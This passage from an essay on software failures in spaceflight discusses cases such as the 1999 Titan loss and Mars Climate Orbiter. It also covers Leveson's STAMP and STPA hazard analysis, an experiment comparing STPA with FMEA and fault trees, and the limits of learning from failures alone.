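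One of her cases is a Titan rocket that carried a military satellite in April 1999. Before launch, an engineer at the site noticed that the software reported no roll when it should have registered the Earth's rotation. The engineer left a voice mail with Lockheed Martin's office in Denver and e-mailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. The Denver engineers never spoke to her directly. Someone had entered a wrong constant in a data file, which reduced every roll measurement to zero. The tests had used default constants instead of the real ones. The upper stage lost control and left the satellite in a useless orbit.

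Leveson's claim about specifications fits some of the five better than others:

| Loss | Did the software do what its specification required? |
|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Yes, it shut down after an error, as required |
| Mars Polar Lander | Yes, because the rule against early readings never reached the software specification |
| SOHO | Yes on board, but the changed ground script lacked a command |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | No, if the interface specification required metric units, as the board found |
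| Titan | No, the constant was a typing error |

Titan is the only exception Leveson makes, and she qualifies it with "perhaps". She also reports how Mars Climate Orbiter's developers explained the wrong unit. They accepted that the specification required metric units. However, they had reused software from Mars Global Surveyor and replaced its thruster equation without noticing that the old equation included the conversion factor of 4.45. The test compared the output with a hand calculation that contained the same mistake. The developers' account weakens her claim about specifications but supports her claim about organisations, because nobody had marked the factor clearly in the code.

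Leveson also cites Robyn Lutz's study of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related ones came mostly from wrong requirements and misunderstood interfaces. However, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of the study, reports that in about half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software did not follow its functional requirements. Both can be true, since a programmer who misunderstands an interface may write code that breaks a requirement. Testing against a specification catches code that departs from it but not code that follows a wrong requirement, so errors that survive until flight should be in the requirements more often than errors found on the ground.

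### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* develops this argument into a general model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any part broke. A controller (software, an operator or a manager) gives commands and receives feedback. Its commands depend on its process model, which is its representation of the system's state, such as a spacecraft's state estimate.

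STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the model to look for hazards before an accident. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps, applied here to an invented packing arm inside a fence:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injury, and the hazard is that the arm moves while a person is within reach.
2. Draw the control loop. The software orders the arm to move or stop. A switch on the gate provides feedback, and the process model contains the value "cell empty" or "person inside".
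3. Find the orders that could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four types, which the table applies to "stop".
4. Work out how each could happen, and write a requirement to prevent it.

| Type of unsafe order | Example for "stop" |
|---|---|
| Missing | Someone enters and the arm keeps moving |
| Given when it is harmful | The arm stops while pressing someone against the belt |
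| Too early or too late | The arm stops after it has hit someone |
| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The arm restarts with someone still inside |

An order can be missing even when the switch works and the program follows its specification. For example, if a worker climbs through a gap in the fence, the gate stays shut and the software keeps the value "cell empty", because it uses the shut gate as proof that nobody is inside. The new requirement is to detect people in the cell directly.

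The same analysis applies to managers. At the British plant, someone had bypassed the power cut-off two years before a fatal accident. An analyst would ask what feedback the managers had about whether the cut-off still worked.

### Whether STPA finds more hazards

STPA is usually compared with two older methods, fault trees, like the one JPL's experts drew for Mars Polar Lander, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts consider what happens if each part fails. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. They are hardly neutral, and they also worked on Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues' *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*, which describes STPA as able to identify software and design errors.

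Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran a more independent test in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups, and every group applied each of the three methods to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance.

| Method | Average share of the safety requirements found | Average time |
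|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements but took the longest, which contradicts the claim about cost. It found 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time, so it still found slightly more per hour.

The shares add up to exactly 100%, so either no requirement was found with more than one method or the count included duplicates. The first would mean that the STPA groups missed everything found with the other methods, contrary to Leveson and Thomas's claim. If duplicates were counted, the figures can't show what each method missed. Either way, the total leaves out requirements that all the groups overlooked. The students were beginners, and there were only three group reports for each method. The experiment is moderate evidence that beginners list more requirements with STPA, but it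 didn't test whether those requirements prevent accidents.

Another objection is that the results depend on the analyst. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) advises practice with a qualified instructor, and *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for newcomers "who may get stuck" and for finding gaps in the scenarios. STPA can also produce a long list of scenarios without probabilities, which makes it hard to decide what to fix first. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but a guide from VTT, a Finnish research centre, treats ranking as an extension to the four steps. The older methods are still useful for parts with known failure rates. A team with enough time could use FMEA for the parts and STPA for the interactions between them.

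### Hindsight and the choice of cases

After an accident, anyone can name a test that would have caught the error. Leveson warns that it is much harder to prove that engineers would have chosen that test beforehand. Her own comparison of five losses has a related weakness because it includes no successful missions. She found complacency, poor communication and weak reviews in the losses, but she can't show that these problems were less common in missions that succeeded.

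NASA's Mars review compared three successful missions (Mars Global Surveyor, Mars Pathfinder and Deep Space 1) with three failed ones (Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and the Deep Space 2 probes). The failed missions had capable but inexperienced managers without enough senior support. The review also judged Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander underfunded by at least 30%. Together they cost about $190 million, slightly less than Pathfinder alone.

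This is better evidence than failures alone, but six missions are very few. If exactly three of the six share some irrelevant feature, there is a 1 in 20 chance that those three are the successes. A reviewer who checks 20 independent features of this kind has a 64% chance of finding at least one that matches the successes perfectly by coincidence.

The successful missions had software trouble too. Remote Agent deadlocked on Deep Space 1, and Prokop lists a timing error on Pathfinder as a close call, but both missions recovered. An engineer who studies only lost spacecraft will learn little about how teams recover from errors.

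Prokop judged that a reboot would have fixed only 4 of the 55 incidents in her survey, and just 1 of the 47 in which software gave wrong output. This is a good reason not to rely on restarting to fix misreadings. She also judged that extra code could have prevented 40% of the incidents. Tests of existing code would easily overlook missing code, so she recommends testing with unexpected inputs. Prokop acknowledges that these judgements are subjective and made in hindsight.

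A survey can also contain errors. Prokop's table lists SOHO as a lost mission, although the spacecraft returned to full operation. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, which reviews more than two dozen mishaps, does not claim to be complete and notes that it is sometimes hard to be sure software was to blame. Routine incident reports, like the 1,580 from Voyager and Magellan, are less selective because teams file them whether or not the spacecraft is lost.

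### Writing a lesson that another team can use

A finding can be too specific to help another project or too vague to change what its engineers do. The table gives possible wordings for three cases.

| Finding | Too narrow | Too broad | Usable elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jolt of ignition stopped NEAR's engine | Raise this accelerometer's limit | Test more | List the planned events that disturb each sensor, and discard its readings during them |
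| DART's collision avoidance used the false position estimate | Correct this receiver's speed reading | Improve systems engineering | Give each protective check a sensor that the main estimate does not use |
| A wrong constant zeroed Titan's roll data | Correct the constant | Communicate better | Test with the exact data file that will fly |

A reviewer can check each wording in the last column against a new design, but the lesson helps only if someone does so. NASA published the DART board's call for independent collision sensing, but Japan launched Hitomi more than a decade after DART with the same weakness in its fault protection. A designer who read the DART recommendation as advice about collisions would have had no reason to apply it to a telescope such as Hitomi.

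Investigators also need to record the conditions in which a lesson holds. Leveson considers the Ariane engineers' reluctance to change working software well founded, because changes often introduce errors. But leaving the software unchanged was safe only while the rocket flew like an Ariane 4.
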